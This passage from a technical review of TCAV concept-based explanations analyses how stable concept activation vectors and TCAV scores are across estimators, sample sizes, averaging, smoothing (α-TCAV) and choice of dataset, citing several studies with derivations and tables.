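The difference of means follows the rule closely, logistic regression follows it in part, and the SVM hardly follows it at all. Using six times as many random images lowers the SVM's variability by only about a tenth. The constant is also large in the income network, at 0.61 for "female" and 0.70 for "male" in the first layer. The curve was fitted only up to 300 random images, so it cannot show what happens at 3,000. Randomness in the fitting is a plausible reason for the SVM's remaining variability, since Martin reduced the spread of his SVMs by averaging over seeds.

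Wenkmann and Garreau do not regard the seed as important. For the income network, they plotted variability against $m$ for several seeds, and the curves almost coincided. This shows that the CAVs vary about equally for each seed, but it does not measure how far apart the CAVs from two seeds lie.

In the same network, a stronger penalty on large weights made the logistic regression CAVs more stable. As the penalty grows, the logistic CAV shrinks and its direction approaches that of the difference of means (own calculation). The choice of optimiser (plain gradient descent or one of two common refinements) mostly changed the level of variability and did not change the trend.

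### Computing time and FastCAV

Wenkmann and Garreau found that computing time grew in proportion to the number of random examples, $m$, for logistic regression, the SVM and the difference of means, and with the square of $m$ for curved boundaries. On the income network, the difference of means had the lowest variability for any given amount of computing time. They advise anyone who needs a stable CAV to use the difference of means with as many random examples as computing time allows. They give different advice for a stable score, because the score may keep varying after the CAV has settled.

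FastCAV, the estimator that Schmalwasser and colleagues built for very large layers, also works with averages. It takes the mean of the concept examples and subtracts the mean of all examples, concept and random together. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, set this formula beside the difference of means, and a line of algebra connects the two. With $n$ concept examples and $m$ random ones,

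$$\hat\mu_C - \hat\mu_{\text{all}} = \hat\mu_C - \frac{n\hat\mu_C + m\hat\mu_R}{n+m} = \frac{m}{n+m}\,(\hat\mu_C - \hat\mu_R),$$

where $\hat\mu_C$, $\hat\mu_R$ and $\hat\mu_{\text{all}}$ are the means of the concept examples, the random examples and all examples. FastCAV therefore points in exactly the same direction as the difference of means, and after scaling to length 1 the two CAVs are identical (own derivation). Everything that Martin found about the consistency of the difference of means applies to FastCAV too. So does the speed: Wenkmann and Garreau cite Schmalwasser and colleagues for an average speed-up of 46.4 times and credit it to the difference of means.

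The formula also shows why length matters when comparing variability. The unscaled FastCAV vector always points the same way as the difference of means, but with equal numbers of concept and random examples it is half as long, so its variability is a quarter as large.

### How many concept examples are enough?

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed in their theorem because labelled concept images are costly, with about 50 per concept in a widely used collection, while random images are almost free. But an analyst who asks whether a colleague with other striped images would get the same CAV has to let both sets vary, as Schnoor and colleagues do. If the two sets are independent, the variability of the difference of means is

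$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{m},$$

with $\Sigma_x$ for the covariance matrix of a single concept example. Adding random examples shrinks only the second term. With the distances that Martin measured at mixed8, 34 new striped images and 33 random ones give a variability of about 520. About 335 random training images, which is what a set of 500 leaves after the split, bring it down to about 200. No number of random images brings it below 167, and from there only more striped images help (own calculations).

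Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, tested how many concept examples a CAV needs. They were interested in object detectors for automated driving, which find and label several objects in one picture, and tested three detectors and three image classifiers. They used the concepts stripes, zigzags and dots for the classifiers, and "head", "torso" and "legs" for the detectors. They made the detector examples by pasting cut-out body parts onto random noise.

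They trained each CAV 15 times and multiplied two quantities to get what they call concept retrieval stability:

$$\text{stability} = \text{separability} \times \text{consistency}.$$

Consistency here is the average cosine similarity between the 15 CAVs. Separability is the average F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well each CAV's classifier recognises the concept in held-back images while avoiding false positives. The CAVs are relative, with the other concepts as the contrast.

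Stability is the product of consistency and separability, so CAVs that are consistent but separate examples poorly get a low score. In the last ResNet-50 layer tested, the activations were averaged over all channels (the features the layer computes), leaving one value per position. This gave a consistency of 0.976 but a separability of only 0.423, so the stability was 0.413.

Averaging over positions and keeping the channels worked much better. In the fifth tested layer of ResNet-50, it raised consistency from 0.705 to 0.953 and stability from 0.673 to 0.900. In the first tested layer of the detector YOLOv5, stability rose from 0.199 to 0.732. Averaging leaves fewer numbers to estimate, and the position of the stripes in the picture no longer matters. At Martin's layer mixed9, it would reduce the CAV from 131,072 entries to 2,048 (own calculation). However, the CAV can no longer represent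 a concept such as "sky", for which position is informative.

Mikriukov and colleagues trained CAVs on 20, 40, 60 and 80 examples per concept. Stability rose with the number of examples, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 examples in their discussion, and in their conclusion they call 60 the minimum for high stability in most cases. An average concept in the collection mentioned above has 50 images, which is below that minimum of 60.

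Their test doesn't isolate the effect of drawing new concept examples, though. They describe the 15 runs as differing in their initial conditions, so part of what they measured may be chance in the fitting. They also had 100 examples per concept, so if the runs used different selections of 80, any two selections shared at least 60 examples. This overlap makes the CAVs look more alike than they would with new images.

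Wenkmann and Garreau also found that larger concept sets gave steadier CAVs, but they too drew every set from one fixed pool, so the larger sets may overlap more. The rate of improvement depended on the layer and the type of data, and they don't say how many examples are enough.

There is probably no single number to find. For the difference of means, the average cosine similarity between two independently drawn CAVs is roughly

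$$\frac{D^2}{D^2 + V},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the true means of the concept and random examples and $V$ is the variability (own calculation). An average of 0.95 requires $V$ to be no more than about a nineteenth of $D^2$. A concept whose images resemble one another and lie far from random images reaches this with few examples. A varied concept needs more. At mixed8, Martin's grassland images lay 98.8 from their mean on average, against 75.3 for the striped ones. If both concepts were equally far from the random images, an analyst would need about 17 grassland images for every ten striped ones to get the same similarity. Martin also cites a medical study by Cai and colleagues (2019) in which about 20 examples gave CAVs with high cosine similarity.

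### Unstable gradients

Sensitivities can also be unstable because gradients can change sharply when the input changes slightly. Mikriukov and colleagues measured this effect by comparing ordinary gradients with ones smoothed by SmoothGrad, which adds a little random noise to 50 copies of a picture and averages their gradients.

In every layer they tested in ResNet-50 and YOLOv5, both methods gave the sensitivity the same sign in at least 90% of cases. Layers near the input were the least stable. With CAVs that kept all positions, smoothing changed the size of the sensitivities by an average of 31.3% in the first ResNet-50 layer they tested and 0.7% in the last. They recommend smoothing for early layers, although it takes more than 50 times as much computation.

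Many of these sign changes cancel out in the TCAV score. In that first layer, smoothing turned 80 of 1,500 sensitivities from negative to positive and 66 from positive to negative, so the share of positive sensitivities across three concepts combined rose only from 0.489 to 0.498 (own calculation).

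## Why the score can stay unstable after the direction has settled

An analyst who computes the CAV as a difference of means and uses enough random examples gets almost the same CAV on every run. The TCAV score can still change because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and a slight change in the CAV's direction can flip that sign when the sensitivity is close to zero.

### One input's vote

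Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the sensitivity of a single input behaves like the CAV itself. Over many draws of random examples it approximately follows a bell curve, whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Schnoor and colleagues turn this into a simple model,

$$S \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu, \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV, $\mu$ is the sensitivity the input would have with unlimited examples, and $\sigma^2$ sets the size of the noise. The input votes 1 if $S$ is positive, which happens with probability

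$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The variance of the vote is $p(1-p)$. The table gives this variance for $\sigma = 1$ (own calculations).

| Long-run sensitivity $\mu$ | $N = 50$ | $N = 500$ | $N = 5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

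In the top row, the sensitivity gets closer to zero with more examples, but it remains as likely to be positive as negative, so the vote is random for every $N$. In the other rows, the vote eventually settles, but an input with a tenth of the sensitivity needs a hundred times as many examples for its vote to settle equally well.

### Why more class inputs may not help

All the inputs share one CAV, so if an unlucky draw of examples turns the CAV, many sensitivities move in the same direction. Averaging the votes then cancels less of the error than it would if the errors were independent. Independent errors would largely cancel, and with 150 neutral inputs ($\mu = 0$) the standard deviation of the score would be only √(0.25/150), or 0.041.

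Suppose the sensitivities of any two neutral inputs have correlation $r$ over repeated draws. The covariance of their votes is then $\arcsin(r)/(2\pi)$, and the variance of the score for $q$ such inputs is

$$\frac{1}{4q} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)\frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}.$$

For $r = 0.5$ and 150 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.29, seven times the value for independent votes. Using ten thousand inputs would not noticeably reduce it, because only the first term shrinks as inputs are added. If the errors of the CAV are equally large in all directions, $r$ is the cosine similarity between the two inputs' gradients (own derivations). Adding zebra photographs therefore does little to stabilize the score if the network's gradients for them are very similar.

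### Borderline inputs and the plateau

Wenkmann and Garreau expected the variance of the score to fall with the number of random examples, as the variability of the CAV did. In many of their settings it fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to "borderline points", class inputs on or near the decision boundary. Every other input's contribution to the score settles as the CAV settles. The covariance between the contributions of two borderline points stays constant, so the variance of the score also stays constant.

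The relevant boundary is where the sensitivity is zero, meaning the gradient is perpendicular to the CAV. This is different from the hyperplane that separates concept examples from random examples. A photograph can lie exactly on that hyperplane and still have a large sensitivity.

In their introduction, Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau to points with zero sensitivity, while their later explanation also includes points near the boundary. In the model above, the variance persists indefinitely only if $\mu$ is exactly zero, which would be a rare coincidence for an input with a non-zero gradient. If the gradient is zero, the sensitivity is zero for every CAV, so the input always votes 0 and adds no variance. A plateau over the range they tested, up to 300 random examples, only requires $\mu$ to be close to zero. For $\mu = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 1$, the variance of the vote is 0.243 with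 50 examples and 0.211 with 300, which would look almost flat on a chart. With 10,000 examples it would be 0.001 (own calculations).

A plateau suggests that unusually many inputs have sensitivities close to zero, or that the CAV has not settled. A few small sensitivities are not enough to cause one. Suppose the long-run sensitivities of a large class spread smoothly across zero. As $N$ grows, the band of values small enough to flip sign narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the share of inputs inside it shrinks at the same rate. The share of pairs with both inputs inside the band falls like $1/N$. In a large class these pairs produce most of the score's variance, so that variance would fall about as fast as the CAV's (own derivation).

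The curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted suggest that the scores are unstable partly because the CAV is still unsettled. They used the form $a/m + b$ for both the scores and the CAVs, and $b$ is again the part that remains when more random examples are added. The table compares the two constants for two layers of ResNet-50 and one layer of the sentiment classifier. The last column is the square root of the one before it (own calculation).

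| Layer | Estimator | Remaining CAV variability | Remaining score variance | Remaining standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic regression | 0.100 | 0.0013 | 0.037 |
| | SVM | 0.488 | 0.0031 | 0.055 |
| | Difference of means | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | Logistic regression | 0.064 | 0.0006 | 0.024 |
| | SVM | 0.538 | 0.0054 | 0.073 |
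| | Difference of means | below 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |
| Sentiment, encoder 4 | Logistic regression | 0.096 | 0.0226 | 0.150 |
| | SVM | 0.298 | 0.0368 | 0.192 |
| | Difference of means | below 0.001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.001 |

In each of these layers, the estimator whose CAVs remained most variable also had the most remaining variance in its score. The match is looser at the sentiment classifier's second encoder layer, where logistic regression had steadier CAVs than the SVM but more score variance. The difference of means again had the least score variance.

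The sentiment rows are the most informative because the plateau disappears with the difference of means even though the network and the texts stay the same. Exact zeros could explain this only if many gradients were orthogonal to the logistic regression CAV but not to the difference-of-means CAV, which seems unlikely because Wenkmann and Garreau describe the CAVs from different estimators as very similar. A likelier explanation is that many texts have small sensitivities and the logistic regression CAV still moves enough to flip their signs. Their argument therefore requires only that sensitivities be small for the number of examples used. The constants come from fits that end at 300 examples, so they cannot show whether the remaining plateaus would persist at 3,000.

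Schnoor and colleagues also used difference-of-means CAVs, on photographs of birds. As they raised the number of examples from 40 to 400, the variance of the ordinary TCAV score fell, though generally more slowly than the variance of the CAV. They attribute this partly to all inputs sharing the same CAV.

### When the score can only be 0 or 1

At some layers, sharing a CAV has an extreme effect. Many image classifiers end with average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid of activations with its mean, followed by a linear map from these means to the logits. Take the last layer before the pooling, with $G$ positions, and write $a_{gc}$ for the activation of channel $c$ at position $g$. The logit of class $k$ is

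$$h_k(a) = b_k + \sum_c u_{kc}\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_{gc},$$

where $u_{kc}$ is the weight of channel $c$ for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. Its gradient has the entries

$$\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a_{gc}} = \frac{u_{kc}}{G}.$$

No activation appears on the right-hand side, so the gradient is the same for every input. Every zebra photograph therefore has the same sensitivity to "striped", and the TCAV score is 1 if that sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise (own derivation). The argument fails with max pooling, because the gradient then depends on which position has the largest activation.

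For a neutral concept at such a layer, the score jumps between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, however many photographs the analyst collects. A concept with a weak but clearly positive effect scores 1, the same as a concept with a strong effect. The sensitivity itself, reported with its spread over several runs, would be more informative than the score.

Inception v3 has this structure after mixed10. But Martin took the derivative of the class probability, which mixes the logits of all classes. Along the CAV it equals

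$$p_k \sum_{j \ne k} p_j\,(S_k - S_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$ and $S_j$ is the sensitivity of that class's logit. At mixed10 the values $S_j$ are the same for all inputs and only the probabilities differ. If $S_k$ is the largest or the smallest of them, the score is still exactly 1 or 0. Otherwise, two zebra photographs can vote differently when the network's second guess is a horse for one and a tiger for the other (own derivation).

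Intermediate scores are therefore possible in Martin's experiments, but the directional derivatives for his inputs still tend to have the same sign at mixed10. This is a plausible reason why no estimator produced stable scores for "grassland" and "lion" at that layer, and why random CAVs also produced especially variable scores there.

### Averaging several runs

Kim and colleagues dealt with unstable scores by averaging. The multi-run score from $s$ CAVs, each trained on its own random examples, is

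$$T_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j,$$

where $T_j$ is the TCAV score of run $j$. If the runs are independent and each has variance $V_T$, the average has variance $V_T/s$. This works for neutral inputs too. Ten coin tosses average close to one half more reliably than one toss does.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this with a fixed supply of 2,000 random images. They divided the images among $s$ runs, for different values of $s$, and measured how much the average varied over ten repetitions. The variance fell roughly as $1/s$, even though each run had fewer images as $s$ grew.

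Averaging also changes the quantity that the analyst estimates. With $N/s$ examples per run, the expected vote of an input is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s}}\right),$$

which is closer to 0.5 than the expected vote from a single CAV trained on all $N$. Take 500 examples, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. One CAV gives a positive vote with probability 0.987, while ten runs of 50 examples give an average vote of 0.76 (own calculation). A published multi-run score of 0.76 could thus come from a class in which every input has a positive long-run sensitivity. Two analysts who both average many runs will also disagree systematically if one uses 50 random examples per run and the other 500.

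Nor can more runs average away the error from the concept examples, which Wenkmann and Garreau reuse in every run.

### A threshold above zero

Martin noticed a different problem with signs at mixed10. A "striped" CAV gave 150 images of noise the same TCAV score as 150 zebra photographs, and a "dotted" CAV gave the zebras the same score as "striped" did. The sensitivities behind these equal scores were distributed very differently. He therefore proposed counting only sensitivities above a threshold $\theta$ (his $\lambda$):

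$$T_\theta = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x) > \theta\right].$$

He first tried $\theta = 0.05$, which removed nearly all the positive votes of the noise images and none of the signal from the zebras. To set the threshold less arbitrarily, he trained 20 random CAVs with the difference of means and computed their sensitivities for 150 zebra photographs. From these 3,000 values he took

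$$\theta = \mu_{\text{rand}} + 2\sigma_{\text{rand}},$$

the mean plus two standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them exceed this threshold (own calculation), so a random CAV would score about 0.02 on average instead of about 0.5. Martin argues that a thresholded score of 0.3 would then be significant, whereas an ordinary score of 0.3 probably is not.

The threshold moves the jump in the score from zero to $\theta$ but does not remove it. An input with a sensitivity just above $\theta$ can stop counting toward the score as easily as an input just above zero could before. The score becomes steadier only if fewer inputs lie near $\theta$ than near zero, and Martin did not measure how much the thresholded score varies from run to run. The 3,000 values also come from only 20 CAVs. At a layer where the sensitivities of all inputs move together, a single random CAV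 could by chance put most of the zebra images above the threshold, even though the average score of random CAVs stays low.

A thresholded score of 0 is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the concept pushes the input strongly away from the class or that the concept has no effect.

Martin's use of probabilities explains part of his success with the noise images. The formula for mixed10 above multiplies the differences between logits by $p_k$, the probability of zebra, which is presumably close to zero for noise. The sensitivity can therefore be positive but tiny. It can also be tiny for the clearest photographs, because the other probabilities $p_j$ add up to only 0.001 when the probability of zebra is 99.9%. A threshold can therefore discard these photographs too. With logits neither effect occurs, but noise and zebras would then have identical sensitivities at mixed10, and no threshold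 could separate them (own derivation).

### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

Schnoor and colleagues remove the jump itself. In α-TCAV, an input with sensitivity $S$ contributes

$$\Phi(\alpha S)$$

instead of 1 or 0. The contribution is 0.5 at $S = 0$ and approaches 1 or 0 as the sensitivity grows in either direction. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the steepness. As it approaches zero, every input contributes 0.5, and as it grows without limit, α-TCAV turns back into ordinary TCAV.

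In the invented example with five zebra photographs, the score fell from 0.8 to 0.6 when the sensitivity of photograph D went from 0.2 to −0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, D's contribution falls only from 0.66 to 0.34, and increases for other photographs make up for it. The smooth score is 0.71 for the first CAV and 0.73 for the second (own calculations).

The result depends on $\alpha$, and Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for different purposes. The first reproduces the average of the multi-run score. In their model, the expected contribution of an input is

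$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\alpha S)] = \Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2/N}}\right).$$

Setting this equal to the expected vote from $s$ runs of $N/s$ examples and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}.$$

The second value turns the contribution into a probability. If the analyst starts with no opinion about $\mu$ and then observes the sensitivity $S$, the probability that $\mu$ is positive is $\Phi(\sqrt{N}S/\sigma)$. The contribution equals this probability when

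$$\alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose $N = 500$, $\sigma = 1$ and the analyst observes a sensitivity of 0.05. Ordinary TCAV counts this as a full vote, whereas it contributes 0.87 with $\alpha^\dagger$ and 0.65 with $\alpha^*$ for ten runs. The next table applies the formulas to two inputs with the same $N$ and $\sigma$, again with ten runs for the multi-run score and for $\alpha^*$ (own calculations). Cells give the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

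| Score for one input | Neutral input, $\mu = 0$ | Positive input, $\mu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.99 (0.11) |
| Multi-run score | 0.50 (0.16) | 0.76 (0.14) |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.10) |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.94 (0.11) |

Schnoor and colleagues report that, for the neutral input, $\alpha^*$ has about a third less variance than the multi-run score. But averaging does not always reduce variance. For the positive input, the multi-run score varies more than the score from a single CAV trained on all 500 examples, because the sign is much less certain in each small run.

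The column for the neutral input would look the same for any $N$. With $\alpha^\dagger$, a neutral input's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and adding examples does not narrow that range because the curve steepens as $N$ grows. At a layer where all inputs share one gradient, the score of a whole class would behave the same way. The smooth score is less erratic there than a coin toss, but it settles only if the analyst keeps $\alpha$ fixed, in which case the contribution converges on $\Phi(\alpha\mu)$. The analyst then has to justify that choice of $\alpha$, and the score depends on the scale of the gradients and of the CAV.

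### From one input to a class

A single value of $\sigma$ does not suit a whole class, because the same error in the CAV moves some inputs' sensitivities more than others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity $S_i$ by its own standard deviation $\tau_i$ over repeated draws of the examples. The class score is

$$\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{i} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

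with $\kappa = 1$ for probabilities and $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ to match the multi-run score. An input with a gradient of zero contributes 0.5. Multiplying the CAV by a positive number changes $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ equally, so the length of the CAV does not affect the score.

For the difference of means, the analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ without training more CAVs. If $g_i$ is the gradient of input $i$, then

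$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_i \cdot x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_i \cdot z)}{m},$$

where $x$ is the activation list of a concept example and $z$ that of a random example. This takes one dot product per example and input, and the analyst never has to store a covariance matrix with 131,072 rows (own derivation from their covariance formula).

Schnoor and colleagues prove that the matched class score has the same mean as the multi-run score and no larger variance. The proof accounts for the dependence between inputs that share a CAV. Suppose the analyst knows the pooled CAV, computed from all the examples, but not how the examples are divided into runs. The CAVs of the separate runs then scatter around the pooled CAV, and the probability that input $i$ gets a positive vote in a run is exactly $\Phi(S_i/(\tau_i\sqrt{s-1}))$. The smooth score is therefore the expected multi-run score given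 the pooled CAV. The proof assumes that the CAVs are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their covariance. If the covariance is estimated, the match may not be exact.

They tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained a nonlinear classifier on top, so the gradients could differ between inputs. The tests covered three training seeds, ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 examples. For each setting, they drew 250 difference-of-means CAVs and compared the smooth scores with a multi-run score from five batches.

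Ordinary TCAV varied most in every setting. The matched version varied least, and its average stayed close to the multi-run score. Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The rank correlation was close to one both between the matched version and the multi-run score and between the probability version and ordinary TCAV. An analyst who only ranks clearly different concepts would therefore get much the same ranking with or without smoothing.

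They also checked individual inputs against the signs from a reference CAV, estimated from separate data. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a contribution and the reference sign, coded as 0 or 1. The probability version did best when the reference pooled all birds, and the matched version was more robust when the reference gave each species equal weight. The check left out inputs whose reference sign was uncertain, so it gives little evidence about the borderline inputs that motivated the method.

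### Several modest runs or one large one

The two groups give opposite advice to an analyst with a fixed supply of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend that anyone who needs a stable score do several runs, each with a modest number of random examples. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the examples and smoothing the score.

Using several runs is most justified when borderline inputs dominate. The table shows our own calculations for 2,000 examples divided among different numbers of runs, with $\sigma = 1$ and ordinary votes.

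| Runs | Examples per run | Standard deviation, $\mu = 0$ | Mean, $\mu = 0.1$ | Standard deviation, $\mu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.085 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.068 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.034 |

Splitting makes the score for the neutral input more stable, but the score for the positive input was most stable with a single run. With 200 runs both scores are stable, mainly because both averages are close to 0.5. An analyst who chose the number of runs only by the variance of the score would keep splitting and get a very consistent score that hardly distinguishes the concepts.

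Wenkmann and Garreau compared several runs with a single ordinary score and did not test smoothing. Their advice to use several runs instead of one ordinary score is sound whenever many sensitivities are close to zero. But the multi-run score is itself a smooth score. If the number of examples per run is fixed, the score converges to an average of $\Phi$ curves as the number of runs grows, and the number of examples per run sets the steepness of those curves. The dispute is therefore over whether to produce the averaged curve by training many CAVs or to calculate it from one.

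For the difference of means, the case for calculation is stronger. Schnoor and colleagues' proof assumes that the runs divide the concept examples among them, as well as the random ones. The proof also applies to Wenkmann and Garreau's design if the analyst treats the concept examples as fixed and counts only the random examples' contribution to $\tau_i$ (own derivation). If the CAVs are also normally distributed, one CAV with the matched curve gives the same average as the separate runs, with no more variance and less training.

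The question remains open for logistic regression and SVMs. With these estimators, the average of the CAVs from small runs may not equal the CAV from all the examples, so the proof does not apply, and Schnoor and colleagues tested only the difference of means. An analyst who uses them can still average several runs, but should report the number of runs and the number of examples in each, since the expected score depends on how many examples each run uses.

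## Changing the dataset, the layer or the trained model

Averaging, smoothing and a larger number of random examples can make a score more stable when the dataset, layer and trained model are fixed. Changing any of those three conditions is a harder test of stability.

### Another collection of concept examples

In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) measured how much a CAV changes when its examples come from a different source. They collected concept examples through knowledge graphs, databases that link terms by relations such as "is a kind of". A user picks an entry such as "cat", and the software fetches images of cats and their subtypes from Wikimedia Commons. For bicycles, bottles, cats, potted plants and sheep, they also trained CAVs on Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the cosine similarities between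 CAVs for the same concept.

| What changed | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Only the random examples | 0.7–0.85 |
| The collection, pretrained network | 0.15–0.35 |
| The collection, fine-tuned network | 0.2–0.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The top row uses different concepts (sport, fruit and motor vehicles), and in the other two the random examples changed along with the concept examples. Tětková and colleagues also used an SVM fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which adds further noise. If each CAV is a fixed direction for its collection plus independent noise, dividing the similarity between collections by the similarity of repeated CAVs from one collection corrects for the noise. Using 0.75 for the latter raises 0.15–0.35 to 0.20–0.47 (own calculation). The corrected figures could be somewhat higher, because the repeated CAVs shared their concept examples. Even so,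 noise seems to explain only part of the gap.

In the same pretrained image network, data2vec, CAVs for related fruit concepts, such as apple and orange, had an average cosine similarity of 0.39, and CAVs for unrelated concepts averaged 0.09. Two CAVs for "cat" from different collections may therefore be no more alike than CAVs for two kinds of fruit.

### What a low cosine similarity means

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 768 dimensions, a common width for networks like data2vec, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a similarity of 0.15 is about four standard deviations above chance (own calculation). Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes chance similarities larger.

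Two CAVs can also differ greatly and still recognise the same pictures. Suppose a layer has two activations, and both are higher for pictures of cats than for other pictures. The CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both separate cats from the rest, although their cosine similarity is 0. Something similar seems to have happened here. In later layers of the fine-tuned networks, CAVs trained on Wikimedia images classified 73–97% of the Pascal images correctly. The figure was 65–85% in the pretrained networks, and 80–90% on Wikimedia's own images.

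Agreement about the pictures doesn't guarantee agreement about the class. If the gradient of the class output is (1, −1), the CAV (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 1 and the CAV (0, 1) gives −1. In general, two CAVs with cosine similarity $c$ are certain to give an input the same sign only if

$$|\cos(g, v_1)| > \sqrt{1 - c^2},$$

where $g$ is the input's gradient and $v_1$ is one of the CAVs. For $c = 0.8$ the threshold is 0.6, and for $c = 0.3$ it is 0.95, which few gradients in a large layer will reach. If gradients pointed in random directions, the signs would differ for 20% of inputs at $c = 0.8$ and for 40% at $c = 0.3$ (own calculations). A low cosine similarity therefore leaves the scores free to disagree, without showing that they do. Tětková and colleagues did not compare TCAV scores.

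### One network, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied explanations as well as directions. They used two labelled image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

A simple method predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each picture. It explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used the ADE20k dataset, but by plaything and road when it used Pascal. NetDissect, which assigns concepts to single neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

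For TCAV, they compared the CAVs learned from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The average cosine similarity was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. The CAVs still recognised their concepts well. The average AUC, the chance that a CAV ranks a picture with the concept above one without it, was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. The two CAVs for "rock" had AUCs of 93% and 83% and a cosine similarity of −0.024.

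Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the distribution of the images is responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but in 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers tested TCAV on only one network and, like Tětková and colleagues, compared its vectors, not its scores. Their results for the other two methods make it likely that TCAV's scores would change too, but don't show by how much.

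They recommend concept examples whose distribution resembles that of the network's training data. Tětková and colleagues put more weight on variety and on what the user means by the concept. These aims can conflict, for example when a user wants "bicycle" to include drawings but the network was trained only on photographs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The median concept scored 7.6% and the median scene 37.5% on a measure of classifier precision that adjusts for how rare each label is. One explanation of "bathroom" used only concepts that were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, such as "bathtub". They argue that a network can hardly rely on bathtubs to recognise bathrooms if it recognises bathtubs less well. But unreliable signs of a bathtub, a shower and a toilet may together identify a bathroom better than any of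 them identifies its own object. Low learnability is therefore a good reason to distrust a CAV, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept.

### Another kind of random example

The pictures on the other side of the boundary help to define the concept. Suppose every picture in a collection shares a trait, such as studio lighting, that adds the same vector $s$ to its activations. If the concept examples and the random examples both come from that collection, the difference of means removes the trait:

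$$(\mu_C + s) - (\mu_R + s) = \mu_C - \mu_R,$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the two means without the trait. If only the concept examples come from there, $s$ stays in the CAV. Martin took his striped pictures from a texture database and his random ones from ImageNet, so his "striped" CAV also contains whatever separates pictures of textures from ordinary photographs (own derivation). New random pictures from ImageNet would never reveal this.

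In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues encountered the problem with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained CAVs for features that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when trained with random skin images for contrast, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the contrast images were ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature.

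The new contrast changed what the CAVs represented. The CAV for regular vascular structures was now most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, and had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared contrast images. Geometry supports this explanation, because if the means of the regular, irregular and absent groups were equally far apart, the differences between the absent mean and each of the other two would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (own calculation). Both CAVs would then largely measure whether vascular structures are present. An analyst interested in irregularity could contrast irregular structures with regular ones directly.

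Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, but the scores of many medical concepts agreed across layers with either contrast.

### Another layer

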